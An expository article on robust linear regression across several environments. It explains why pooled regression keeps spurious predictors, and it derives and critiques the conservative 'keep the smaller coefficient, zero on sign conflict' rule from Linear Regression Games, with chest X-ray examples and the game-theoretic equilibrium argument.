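# Combining regression coefficients across environments to exclude spurious predictors

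## Regression in several environments and the problem of spurious predictors

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other measured quantities, called predictors. Each predictor's weight, or coefficient, is the amount the prediction changes when that predictor increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. Least squares, the usual method for choosing coefficients, minimizes the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

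Regression data often come from several sources, such as two hospitals or ten different years. Each source is an environment, with its own joint distribution of predictors and outcome. Analysts commonly combine all the data and fit a single model. This is pooled regression, the linear case of empirical risk minimization (ERM) in machine learning. They can also fit the same regression separately in each environment and compare the results. A predictor whose coefficient changes size or sign between environments may have only an accidental relation to the outcome. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2021) studies a game between environments. Under certain conditions, the game's solution is a conservative rule: each predictor gets the coefficient of smaller magnitude if the signs agree, and zero if they conflict.

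### Pooling the scans of two hospitals

The standard example comes from medical imaging. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new images from the same two places, a network trained on both collections had a 0.931 chance of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where guessing would give 0.5. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the same network's chance was 0.815.

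Much of the 0.931 score had little to do with the lungs. A model that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The pooled network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained and tested on each hospital separately. Its higher score on the mixed test set probably came from telling the hospitals apart. A network trained only for that task correctly identified over 99.9% of the images from each hospital. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which appears in the corner of the image.

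The Indiana figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the networks trained on one hospital did no better there. A second experiment by Zech and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the link between hospital and disease raised the score on the training hospitals to 0.899 but lowered it in Indiana to 0.641.

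Newer models have the same weakness. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, studied large networks pre-trained on microscope images of tissue. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, the hospital of origin could be predicted from the networks' features with 88 to 98% accuracy, and all 20 networks lacked robustness to some degree. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, being able to recognize the hospital does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether it does. They gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides and kept the test slides free of it. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, substantially in most configurations, though two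 of the six networks lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides.

### The linear model

These networks are far from linear, but a linear model reproduces the problem and makes it possible to calculate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed the family of models that Ahuja and colleagues later used. In environment $e$,

$$Y_e = \gamma^\top X_e^1 + \eta_e^\top H_e + \varepsilon_e$$

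$$X_e^2 = \alpha_e Y_e + \Theta_e H_e + \zeta_e$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $Y_e$ is the outcome.
- $X_e^1$ is a list of $p$ stable predictors, which influence the outcome in the same way in every environment. Their true coefficients $\gamma$ therefore carry no subscript $e$.
- $H_e$ is a list of $s$ confounders, unmeasured quantities that influence both the outcome and some of the predictors. They are independent of each other and of the stable predictors, with mean zero and variance one. The weights $\eta_e$ give their effects on the outcome.
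- $X_e^2$ is a list of $q$ spurious predictors. The outcome influences them with weights $\alpha_e$, and the confounders influence them through the $q \times s$ matrix of weights $\Theta_e$.
- $\varepsilon_e$ and $\zeta_e$ are independent noise with mean zero.

All predictors have mean zero as well, which costs nothing, because an intercept takes care of any other mean.

For a concrete case, let the outcome be the severity grade that a radiologist gives to a chest X-ray. The extent of cloudy areas in the lungs is a stable predictor: more cloudiness leads to a higher grade, by the same amount in every hospital. Frailty is a confounder. Staff scan frail patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves recognizable marks on the image, and a radiologist who knows that a patient is frail may grade the same image higher. The scanner marks then go along with high grades without influencing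 them. (The model also requires cloudiness and frailty to be unrelated, which is doubtful in a real ward.)

In this example $\alpha_e$ is zero and $\Theta_e$ is not, so the spurious predictor is purely confounded. When $\alpha_e$ is nonzero, the predictor is anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of the outcome. Zech and colleagues mention a plausible case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. A predictor can also be both anti-causal and confounded with the outcome.

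Here, "spurious" refers only to predictors that are correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome. In statistics, the word sometimes also covers irrelevant predictors, which add a little variance to the estimates but no bias. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds.

### Why the ideal predictor leaves accuracy unused

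The ideal predictor for this model is $(\gamma, 0)$, which has the true coefficients on the stable predictors and zero on the spurious ones. It is usually not the most accurate in any given hospital, because scanner marks carry information about frailty, which affects the grade, and $(\gamma, 0)$ ignores that information. Someone who knew that all future patients would come from one of the training hospitals, under unchanged conditions, should use that hospital's own regression.

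The case for $(\gamma, 0)$ depends on unseen environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a new environment to change the equation for $X^2$ in any way. For example, a hospital might buy portable scanners for every ward, or scanners that leave no marks. If $X^2$ can take arbitrarily large values, any nonzero weight on it can produce an arbitrarily large error, so only a predictor that ignores $X^2$ has a finite worst-case error.

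That argument relies on extreme environments, but a similar result holds when the environments are bounded. In *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) considered all environments that share the true relation between the outcome and the stable predictors and that keep the noise variance and the size of the predictors below a fixed bound. The true coefficients uniquely minimize the worst-case error over this class. Any other coefficients have a worst-case error higher by at least the bound times their squared distance from the true ones.

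### Why more data does not help pooled regression

Write $u_e = \eta_e^\top H_e + \varepsilon_e$ for the part of the outcome that the stable predictors leave unexplained, and $X_e$ for all the predictors together. Fan and colleagues give the coefficients that least squares settles on with unlimited data from environment $e$ alone, the environment coefficients:

$$w_e^* = (\gamma, 0) + \left(\mathbb{E}[X_e X_e^\top]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}[X_e u_e]$$

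The second term is the bias. It is zero when no predictor correlates with $u_e$, which is the usual assumption in elementary treatments of regression. Spurious predictors do correlate with $u_e$, so least squares gives them weight to reduce the error. The expectations in the formula are already those of an infinite sample, so a larger data set only brings the estimate closer to $w_e^*$, which includes the bias.

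Pooling the data averages the bias over environments. Fan and colleagues proved that, for equally large environments, the distance between the pooled and true coefficients is, up to constant factors, the size of the average of $\mathbb{E}[X_e u_e]$. This distance is zero only if the environments' biases happen to cancel.

### The environment coefficients with confounders only

For spurious predictors that are confounded but not anti-causal ($\alpha_e = 0$), Ahuja and colleagues worked out the bias exactly. In this case the spurious predictors consist of confounders and noise, both independent of the stable predictors. The two groups are therefore uncorrelated, and least squares solves for each as if the other were absent. For the stable group the answer is $\gamma$. For the spurious group, the covariance matrix of the predictors is $\Theta_e\Theta_e^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{\zeta_e}^2)$,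 where $\sigma_{\zeta_e}^2$ lists the variances of the noise terms in $\zeta_e$, and the covariance with the outcome is $\Theta_e\eta_e$. Multiplying the inverse of the first by the second gives

$$w_e^* = \left(\gamma,\ \left(\Theta_e\Theta_e^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{\zeta_e}^2)\right)^{-1}\Theta_e\eta_e\right)$$

The first part contains nothing specific to the environment. Every symbol in the second part has a subscript $e$.

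With one confounder and one spurious predictor, the second part simplifies to $\theta_e\eta_e/(\theta_e^2 + \sigma_{\zeta_e}^2)$. Suppose frailty affects the scanner marks equally in two hospitals ($\theta_e = 1$, noise variance 1), but the radiologists in hospital A give frailty more weight than those in hospital B. Let the true coefficient on cloudiness be 2, and let each hospital supply half the data.

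| Regression | Effect of frailty on the grade ($\eta_e$) | Coefficient on cloudiness | Coefficient on scanner marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A alone | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hospital B alone | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Pooled | | 2 | 0.35 |
| Ideal predictor | | 2 | 0 |

Compared with the ideal predictor, the pooled weight of 0.35 lowers the mean squared error by an average of 0.245 across the two hospitals. In a third hospital, whose radiologists pay no attention to frailty, it raises the error by the same amount. If those radiologists graded frail patients more leniently, with an effect of −1, the increase would be 0.945.

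Coefficients divide cleanly into constant and varying ones only in the confounder-only case, because an anti-causal predictor can change the coefficients of stable predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which $X^1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X^2$, both with a true weight of 1. The noise in $X^2$ has variance 1, while $X^1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Since $X^2$ is nearly a copy of $Y$, least squares puts almost all the weight on it. The coefficients on $X^1$ and $X^2$ are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Pooling equal shares of data gives 0.06 and 0.94. The coefficient on the stable predictor $X^1$ is therefore far below its true value of 1, and it also varies between environments.

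### Covariate shift is a different problem

Environments can differ a lot without causing this problem. Suppose that $\alpha_e$ and $\Theta_e$ are both zero, so that the second group of predictors is pure noise. One hospital may still treat older patients with much cloudier lungs than the other. As long as a given amount of cloudiness leads to the same average grade in both, each hospital's regression has the coefficients $(\gamma, 0)$, and so does the pooled one. In this situation, called covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes but their relation to the outcome does not. Ahuja and colleagues expect pooled regression, methods that reweight the samples, and methods designed for spurious predictors all to do well here.

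The balanced training set of Zech and colleagues comes close to this situation. The X-rays of the two hospitals looked as different as before, but the difference no longer helped predict pneumonia, and the pooled network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals it was trained on.

Trying to fix the harder problem by making the environments look alike can make results worse. Carretero and colleagues tried this with ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's characteristic shift and scale from the image features. Their combined measure of accuracy and robustness got worse in 34 of 48 configurations and better in 14. They suspect that the correction sometimes removes diagnostic information as well. They tested only two hospitals at a time and only diagnoses with two possible answers, so their finding is more a warning about ComBat than a general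 result.

### What a comparison of environments can reveal

Data from a single environment cannot show which predictors are spurious. Fan and colleagues proved that for any set of coefficients that gives nonzero weight to a spurious predictor, there is an environment, consistent with the same true model, in which those coefficients are the best prediction rule. An analyst with data from that environment alone would see a regression that fits well and no evidence that the predictor is spurious.

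The only further information available to a method that compares coefficients is how they vary between environments, and mixing the data destroys it. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled together digits from different writers, so nobody can use it to check which features of a digit hold from one writer to the next. Keeping the sources separate has no drawback and preserves this information. Methods that test for invariance also use it to look for sets of predictors whose relation to the outcome stays constant.

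Using the variation requires assuming, as Ahuja and colleagues explicitly do, that the coefficients of spurious predictors differ between the available environments. Sometimes they barely differ. Fan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to distinguish cows, usually pictured on grass, from camels, usually pictured on sand. If the usual background appears in 90% of the pictures in one collection and 60% in another, the difference is easy to exploit. Exploiting it takes far more data if the shares are 90% and 89%.

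Sometimes a spurious predictor has the same coefficient in every environment. If doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes at the same rate, the coefficient on the tube can be the same in every hospital, and comparing hospitals will not reveal that it is spurious. A model that relies on the tube may even do well in new hospitals, as Zech and colleagues note. It would fail in an emergency department, on patients who have not yet been treated.

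## The rule for two environments and its guarantee

Suppose that a predictor has the environment coefficient $a$ in one hospital and $b$ in another. The conservative rule turns the two numbers into one:

$$m(a,b)=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } ab\ge 0 \text{ and } |a|\le |b| \\ b & \text{if } ab\ge 0 \text{ and } |b|<|a| \\ 0 & \text{if } ab<0 \end{cases}$$

For each predictor, the rule keeps the coefficient of smaller magnitude if the signs agree and returns zero if they conflict. In the chest X-ray example, the coefficient on cloudiness is 2 at both hospitals, and the coefficient on scanner marks is 0.5 at one and 0.2 at the other, so the combined model has coefficients of 2 on cloudiness and 0.2 on scanner marks.

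Ahuja and colleagues derive this formula from their game, but applying it takes only two ordinary regressions. The result does not depend on how many patients each hospital contributed.

### The point nearest zero

The three cases come down to one description. Mark $a$ and $b$ on a number line and consider the interval between them, including its ends. The rule picks the point of that interval nearest zero:

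$$m(a,b)=\underset{\min(a,b)\,\le\, t\,\le\,\max(a,b)}{\arg\min}\ |t|$$

If the two coefficients have opposite signs, the interval between them contains zero, so the point nearest zero is zero. If they have the same sign, the whole interval lies on one side of zero, and the nearest point is the coefficient with the smaller magnitude. If one coefficient is zero, then zero is an end of the interval and the rule returns it.

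Numerical analysts call this function minmod. *A WENO-type slope-limiter for a family of piecewise polynomial methods* (2016) uses it to choose between competing estimates of a slope. An identity in *A low-dissipation shock-capturing framework with flexible nonlinear dissipation control* (2020) implies that the function is also the median of $a$, $b$ and zero.

### The smaller coefficient or the average

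The obvious alternative is to average the two coefficients. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argued against averaging in a different setting, explaining individual decisions made by a model whose inner workings are hidden. The usual method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a linear regression to its outputs. The regression's coefficients show which features raised or lowered the output.

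People may act on such an explanation, and it would make little sense to tell one loan applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it. If a feature's coefficient is strongly positive in one set of copies and weakly negative in another, the average is still positive, so a person following it would try to increase the feature. The conservative rule drops the feature instead. When the signs agree, the rule gives what Dhurandhar and colleagues call a "reserved estimate", which keeps people from relying on the feature too much.

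They made two environments by resampling the altered copies. They then compared their method, whose theoretical solution is the conservative rule, with averaging LIME's explanations over the same two environments. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the mean gap between the coefficients for one flower and those for similar flowers was 0.143 with averaging and 0.044 with their method. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the rule produces smaller coefficients and smaller coefficients differ by less. A measure of sign consistency, which smaller coefficients do not automatically improve, rose from 0.704 to 0.802, where 1 is perfect. On a dataset of medical expenses, sign consistency was about the same with both methods (0.974 and 0.979).

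The analysts in this application create the environments themselves, so they can add independent noise to each feature to make the features uncorrelated, as the theory requires. Someone comparing two hospitals can't control whether the features are correlated.

### What the guarantee covers

For hospitals, the main argument for the rule is a theorem. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the rule's coefficients are closer than those of pooled regression to the ideal predictor $(\gamma, 0)$. Closeness here is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The result holds for any division of the pooled data between the two environments, apart from a few exact ties. It assumes the linear model with unlimited data, and four further conditions:

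- The spurious predictors are confounded with the outcome but are not effects of it ($\alpha_e = 0$).
- The matrix $\Theta_e$, which holds the confounders' effects on the spurious predictors, is orthogonal in each environment. This means that it is square and that $\Theta_e\Theta_e^\top$ is the identity matrix.
- At least one spurious predictor has different coefficients in the two environments.
- Each regression has a unique solution. For this, every noise term in $\zeta_e$ needs a positive variance, and no stable predictor may be an exact combination of the others.

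The game also requires the bounds on the players' choices to be wide enough to include the environment coefficients, whereas the formula needs no such bounds.

Orthogonality is the least intuitive of the four. In the simplest case, each spurious predictor has its own confounder, with an effect of 1. Two confounders can also affect the same two predictors, as long as their contributions to the correlation between the predictors cancel. For example, the first predictor might be $0.6H_1 + 0.8H_2$ plus noise and the second $-0.8H_1 + 0.6H_2$ plus noise. Their covariance is $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$.

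Ahuja and colleagues call this condition reasonable for models with confounders only, which seems generous. For example, frail patients are more likely to have both scanner marks and heart monitor wires on their X-rays. Frailty then makes these two predictors correlated, unless a second confounder happens to cancel the correlation, and the guarantee does not cover correlated spurious predictors.

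### Why the pooled coefficient cannot be nearer zero

The proof considers each spurious predictor $X_k$ separately. If there are only confounders, $X_k$ is uncorrelated with the stable predictors. It is also uncorrelated with the other spurious predictors, because an orthogonal $\Theta_e$ makes their covariance matrix diagonal. Let $v_e$ be the variance of $X_k$ in environment $e$.

Now write out the mean squared error in environment $e$ as a function of the weight $w$ on this predictor. All products of $X_k$ with other predictors average to zero, so $w$ appears only in $v_e w^2 - 2w\,\mathbb{E}[X_k Y_e]$. Completing the square gives

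$$\text{error}_e(w) = v_e\,(w - w_{e,k}^*)^2 + \text{terms without } w, \qquad w_{e,k}^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_k Y_e]}{v_e}$$

Here $w_{e,k}^*$ is the environment coefficient, equal to $a$ in the first environment and $b$ in the second. Moving the weight away from this coefficient increases the loss by the squared distance times the predictor's variance.

Pooled regression minimizes the average of these costs over all the data. If a share $\pi$ of the data comes from the first environment, it minimizes $\pi v_1 (w-a)^2 + (1-\pi) v_2 (w-b)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

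$$w_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda) b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi v_1}{\pi v_1 + (1-\pi) v_2}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so the pooled coefficient lies in the interval between $a$ and $b$. The conservative rule's coefficient is the point in that interval nearest zero, so the pooled coefficient can equal it but cannot be nearer zero.

The stable predictors do not affect the comparison. Their coefficients are $\gamma$ in both environments, so $\gamma$ minimizes that part of the error in each environment and in the pooled data. Pooled regression therefore returns $\gamma$, and so does the rule, because it keeps any coefficient that is the same in both environments. For both methods, the squared distance from $(\gamma, 0)$ is then the sum of the squared coefficients on the spurious predictors. No term in this sum is larger for the rule than for pooled regression, and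 at least one is smaller unless the methods tie.

Ahuja and colleagues prove the result by subtracting one magnitude from the other for each combination of signs. The interval argument is shorter and slightly more general. It applies to any weighted average of the two coefficients, including the plain average and either hospital's own regression. It also uses orthogonality only to make the spurious predictors uncorrelated, so the confounders' effects could be of any size as long as $\Theta_e\Theta_e^\top$ has zeros off the diagonal.

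### One intercept or two

The proof also depends on every variable having mean zero in each environment. Hospitals differ in their averages, and a single intercept for the pooled data does not remove these differences. The analyst has to fit a separate intercept for each hospital or first subtract each hospital's averages from its data.

With a single intercept, the pooled coefficient can fall outside the interval. Suppose the hospitals with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 on scanner marks contribute equal shares of data, and the marks have a variance of 2 within each hospital. Suppose also that hospital A's average is 2 units higher than hospital B's on both scanner marks and grades, for reasons unrelated to cloudiness. The covariance within the hospitals averages 0.7. The difference between their averages adds 1 to this covariance and raises the variance of the marks from 2 to 3. The pooled coefficient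 is then $1.7/3 \approx 0.57$, larger than in either hospital. A similar difference between hospitals improved the predictions of the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues.

The difference can also favor pooled regression. If hospital A has 2 more units of marks but an average grade 1.4 lower, the two contributions cancel and the pooled coefficient is zero. That happens to be the correct coefficient for the scanner marks, while the rule gives 0.2.

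### Exact ties

Even when every condition holds, the pooled coefficient sometimes equals the rule's. If the signs agree, this happens only when all the data come from the environment with the smaller coefficient. If the signs conflict, it happens when the shares of data make the two biases cancel. For example, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.25 and equal variances, the biases cancel if hospital A supplies one third of the data.

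Ahuja and colleagues describe these exceptions as having measure zero, so a share drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never hit one. A tie is even harder to produce with several spurious predictors, because the same share has to produce it for every one whose coefficient varies. But analysts do not draw shares at random, and they often balance their data. If the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, equal shares give a pooled coefficient of exactly zero.

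The rule's advantage is also small near a tie. If hospital A supplies 34% of the data in the earlier example, the pooled coefficient is 0.005. The theorem guarantees that the rule is closer to the ideal predictor, but not by any minimum amount.

### Conflicting signs and agreeing signs

The table gives the coefficient on one spurious predictor when the hospitals supply equal shares of data and the predictor has the same variance in both, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The ideal coefficient is zero in every case.

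| Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled regression | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the radiologists in hospital B grade frail patients somewhat more leniently than others. The rule excludes the scanner marks and recovers the ideal predictor exactly. The pooled coefficient is small, at 0.125, only because the two hospitals' biases partly cancel. If hospital A supplied 90% of the data, the pooled coefficient would be 0.425, and the rule would still give zero.

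Ahuja and colleagues state the general condition for exact recovery in terms of $\Theta_e\eta_e$, the covariance of the spurious predictors with the outcome. If each entry of $\Theta_e\eta_e$ has opposite signs in the two environments, so do the corresponding coefficients, because each coefficient is the entry divided by a variance. The rule then returns $(\gamma, 0)$. A coefficient of zero in one environment is also enough, as the second row shows. If the radiologists in one hospital ignore frailty, that hospital's regression already has the right coefficient, and the rule selects it even if we don't know which hospital that is.

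The condition must hold for every spurious predictor, which will rarely happen with two environments when there are many such predictors. If each coefficient is independently positive or negative with equal probability, the chance that all five of five spurious predictors have coefficients with opposite signs in the two environments is 1 in 32.

The third row is probably closer to the usual situation. A confounder such as frailty may affect the grade more in one hospital than in another, but it often works in the same direction in both. The rule improves on pooled regression here, reducing the distance from the ideal coefficient from 0.35 to 0.2, but the scanner marks keep 40% of the weight they had in hospital A. When a spurious predictor's coefficients have the same sign in both environments, the rule reduces its weight but does not exclude it.

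How much the rule reduces the pooled magnitude depends on how far apart the two coefficients are. When their signs agree, the reduction is the difference between their magnitudes times the weight on the environment with the larger one. In the last row, the difference is 0.01 and the reduction is only 0.005. If the coefficients were equal, there would be no reduction.

In the third row, the conservative rule does not use all the available information. Under the theorem's assumptions, a stable predictor has exactly the same coefficient in both environments, so the scanner marks, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, must be spurious. An analyst who believed the model could set their weight to zero. With unlimited data, dropping every predictor whose coefficient varies at all would recover the ideal predictor whenever all the spurious coefficients vary, whether or not their signs conflict.

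The conservative rule tolerates small differences between environments. In finite samples every estimated coefficient varies a little, so a strict rule would drop the stable predictors along with the spurious ones unless an analyst used a statistical test to decide which differences are real. The conservative rule needs no such test. If the coefficients on cloudiness are 2.03 and 1.98, it gives 1.98, which does little harm.

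### Distance from the ideal coefficients is not test error

The theorem concerns coefficients, and Ahuja and colleagues also measured performance in their simulations as the squared distance from the ideal coefficients. Someone who wants accurate predictions in a new hospital cares about the prediction error there, which is a different quantity.

Let $c$ be the environment coefficient on scanner marks in the new hospital, where the marks have a variance of 2, as in the training hospitals. By the formula from the proof, a model with the right coefficient on cloudiness and weight $w$ on the marks has an error $2(w-c)^2$ higher than the best linear model for that hospital. The table gives this excess error for models trained on hospitals with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2.

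| Coefficient in the new hospital ($c$) | Ideal predictor ($w=0$) | Conservative rule ($w=0.2$) | Pooled regression ($w=0.35$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.245 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.445 |

If the new hospital is like hospital A, with a coefficient of 0.5, the rule's excess error is $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$. That is four times the 0.045 of pooled regression, although the rule's coefficient is closer to the ideal one. If the coefficient is −0.5, the rule has the smaller excess error, $2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$ against $2 \times 0.85^2 = 1.445$ for pooled regression. The two methods have equal excess error at $c = 0.275$, halfway between their weights. In a hospital like A, the ideal predictor also does worse than both methods.

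Distance from zero does predict error when the spurious relation is as likely to be negative as positive in new environments. If $c$ averages zero over many new hospitals, the mean excess error of a weight $w$ is $2(w^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c))$. The variance term is the same for every method, so the weight nearer zero has the lower mean error. The rule therefore improves on pooled regression by $2(0.35^2 - 0.2^2) = 0.165$ on average. The weight nearer zero also has the lower worst-case error, because if $c$ can be anywhere between $-C$ and $C$, the largest possible excess error is $2(|w| + C)^2$, which increases with $|w|$.

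If $c$ averages 0.35 instead, as it does over the two training hospitals, pooled regression has the best possible weight. The training data alone cannot determine which method is better for the new hospitals, so choosing between them requires a guess about those hospitals.

### When spurious relations change in practice

Sometimes there is a reason to expect a change. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer who sets premiums by predicting claims from a car's safety features and color. Color is correlated with claims but does not cause them. Customers who can query the price may choose a color that lowers their premium without changing their risk of a claim. The insurer's use of the model then weakens the relation between color and claims, so a smaller weight on color is an advantage.

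Kühne and colleagues showed that a model based only on the direct causes of the outcome is safe against such behavior. If the outcome is the effect of its causes plus independent noise, the model's mean squared error equals the variance of that noise, whatever the customers do to the predictors. They also proved that using only the causes can waste information. No one can manipulate some effects of the outcome, and adding these effects to the model never makes it worse in their setting. Aiming for a weight of zero on every predictor that is not a cause is therefore cautious, but sometimes not optimal.

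Studies of real data give the cautious target less support. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only features that causally influence the outcome with models that used all features, on 16 tabular prediction tasks that each had several domains. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more between domains than that of the causal models.

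*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this result means. Many of the non-causal features in those tasks were stable across the domains, so models that used them had an advantage. Several of the causal features were not stable, and Nastl and Hardt had not checked their stability before selecting them. On this reading, the tasks did not meet the assumptions under which causal features should generalize better. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it does not help an analyst whose own data may fail the same assumptions.

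Neither study tested the conservative rule, which is less drastic than dropping every non-causal feature. If a feature has the same coefficient in both environments, the rule keeps that coefficient, whether or not the feature is a cause. If the coefficients differ but have the same sign, the rule gives the feature a weight between those of the ideal predictor and pooled regression, and the rule's error in a hospital like A also falls between theirs.

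The choice of test data also affects which method performs best. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* notes that plain pooled training often achieves the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks for new environments, and attributes this to test sets that contain no harmful change in the spurious relations. Such benchmarks resemble the first two rows of the table of excess errors, where the average is 0.045 for pooled regression and 0.09 for the conservative rule.

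## The game between environments that produces the rule

Ahuja and colleagues arrived at the conservative rule through game theory, which studies situations where each player's result depends on what the others choose. Each player in their game is an environment, which can be pictured as an analyst at one hospital who chooses some coefficients and wants accurate predictions for that hospital's patients.

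In *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, Dasgupta and Maskin define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their example is driving on the right. A driver who switches to the left does worse as long as everyone else stays on the right.

### The ensemble game

The first version of the game addressed a harder problem. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a transformation of the predictors after which the same model, called an invariant predictor, is the best possible in every environment. In the X-ray example, the transformation could drop the scanner marks. With cloudiness as the only predictor, a coefficient of 2 is best in both hospitals, so the ideal predictor is invariant.

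Searching for the transformation and the model together is difficult. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replaced the single model with an ensemble in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. For a given transformation, each environment has one component, and predictions in every environment use the average of all the components. (The later linear version uses the sum, which only changes the scale.) Each hospital's analyst chooses its component to minimize the error in that hospital, taking the other components as given.

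They proved that the ensembles at the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors. The proof requires only that the class of allowed models be closed under addition and under multiplication by any number, as the class of linear functions with unlimited coefficients is. It has two parts, given here for two hospitals whose models are added together.

Suppose first that the sum is an invariant predictor, so it is the best model in the class for each hospital. Whatever an analyst switches to, the new sum is still in the class and cannot have a lower error, so no analyst gains by switching.

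Now suppose that the sum is not the best model for hospital A, and that some other model $w'$ has a lower error there. Analyst A can then switch to

$$\tilde w_A = w' - w_B$$

which makes the sum equal to $w'$. Analyst A gains, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

The second part works because each analyst can move the sum anywhere, so at an equilibrium the sum must be the best choice for every analyst. The theorem does not show how to reach one. In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues improved each environment's component in turn, a procedure called best-response dynamics, with no guarantee that it would converge. In one experiment they colored small pictures of clothing so that the color helped to predict the type of garment, more in one environment than in the other. The ensemble's training accuracy swung between about 88%, when it relied heavily on color, and 75%, when it hardly did,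 as updates to one component increased the reliance on color and updates to the other reduced it. The researchers stopped training once the swings were stable and the accuracy was below a threshold they had picked by looking at the accuracy plot.

### Why the unbounded linear game has no equilibrium

*Linear Regression Games* leaves out the search for a transformation. The two analysts choose coefficient vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the raw predictors, and both hospitals predict with the sum $w_A + w_B$.

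Analyst A can bring the sum $w_A + w_B$ to hospital A's least-squares solution $w_A^*$, the unique minimum of the error there, whatever analyst B has chosen. An equilibrium therefore requires $w_A + w_B = w_A^*$ and, by the same reasoning for analyst B, $w_A + w_B = w_B^*$. Both equations can hold only if $w_A^* = w_B^*$. If so, every pair of vectors with that sum is an equilibrium, and otherwise there is none (Proposition 1 of Ahuja and colleagues).

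If even one coefficient differs between environments, the game has no equilibrium. The hospitals in the X-ray example have the same coefficient on cloudiness, but their coefficients on scanner marks are 0.5 and 0.2. If both analysts start at zero and take turns, analyst A first chooses 0.5 for the marks. Analyst B then chooses −0.3 to bring the sum to 0.2. Analyst A moves to 0.8, and analyst B moves to −0.6. As they continue, the sum alternates between 0.5 and 0.2 while the two choices grow without bound in opposite directions.

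The ideal predictor is not an equilibrium either. It is invariant once a transformation removes the scanner marks, but on the raw predictors each analyst can lower the local error by giving the marks some weight. Without that transformation, the unbounded game yields no useful predictor when hospitals disagree.

### The bound and the existence of an equilibrium

Ahuja and colleagues' only change in the constrained regression game is to require every entry of every analyst's vector to lie between $-W$ and $W$, for some fixed positive number $W$. The game doesn't limit the sum of the vectors directly, but with two analysts each entry of the sum must lie between $-2W$ and $2W$.

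An equilibrium now always exists, by a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1952. As Dasgupta and Maskin state the conditions, each player's set of options must be compact and convex, and each payoff must be continuous in all the choices and quasi-concave in the player's own. The regression game satisfies them all:

- Compact means closed and bounded. The allowed vectors form a box that includes its edges.
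- Convex means that any mixture of two allowed vectors is allowed, which is true of a box.
- The payoff is minus the mean squared error, which varies continuously with the coefficients.
- Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two of a player's options is never worse than the worse of the two. Squared error is bowl-shaped in the coefficients, so this holds too.

Under these conditions each player has at least one best response to any choices of the others, and the best responses form a convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of choices in which everyone is already playing a best response. The unbounded game fails only the first condition, because its coefficients can grow forever. (Debreu's theorem also covers games where one player's choice limits the options of another, which this game does not need.)

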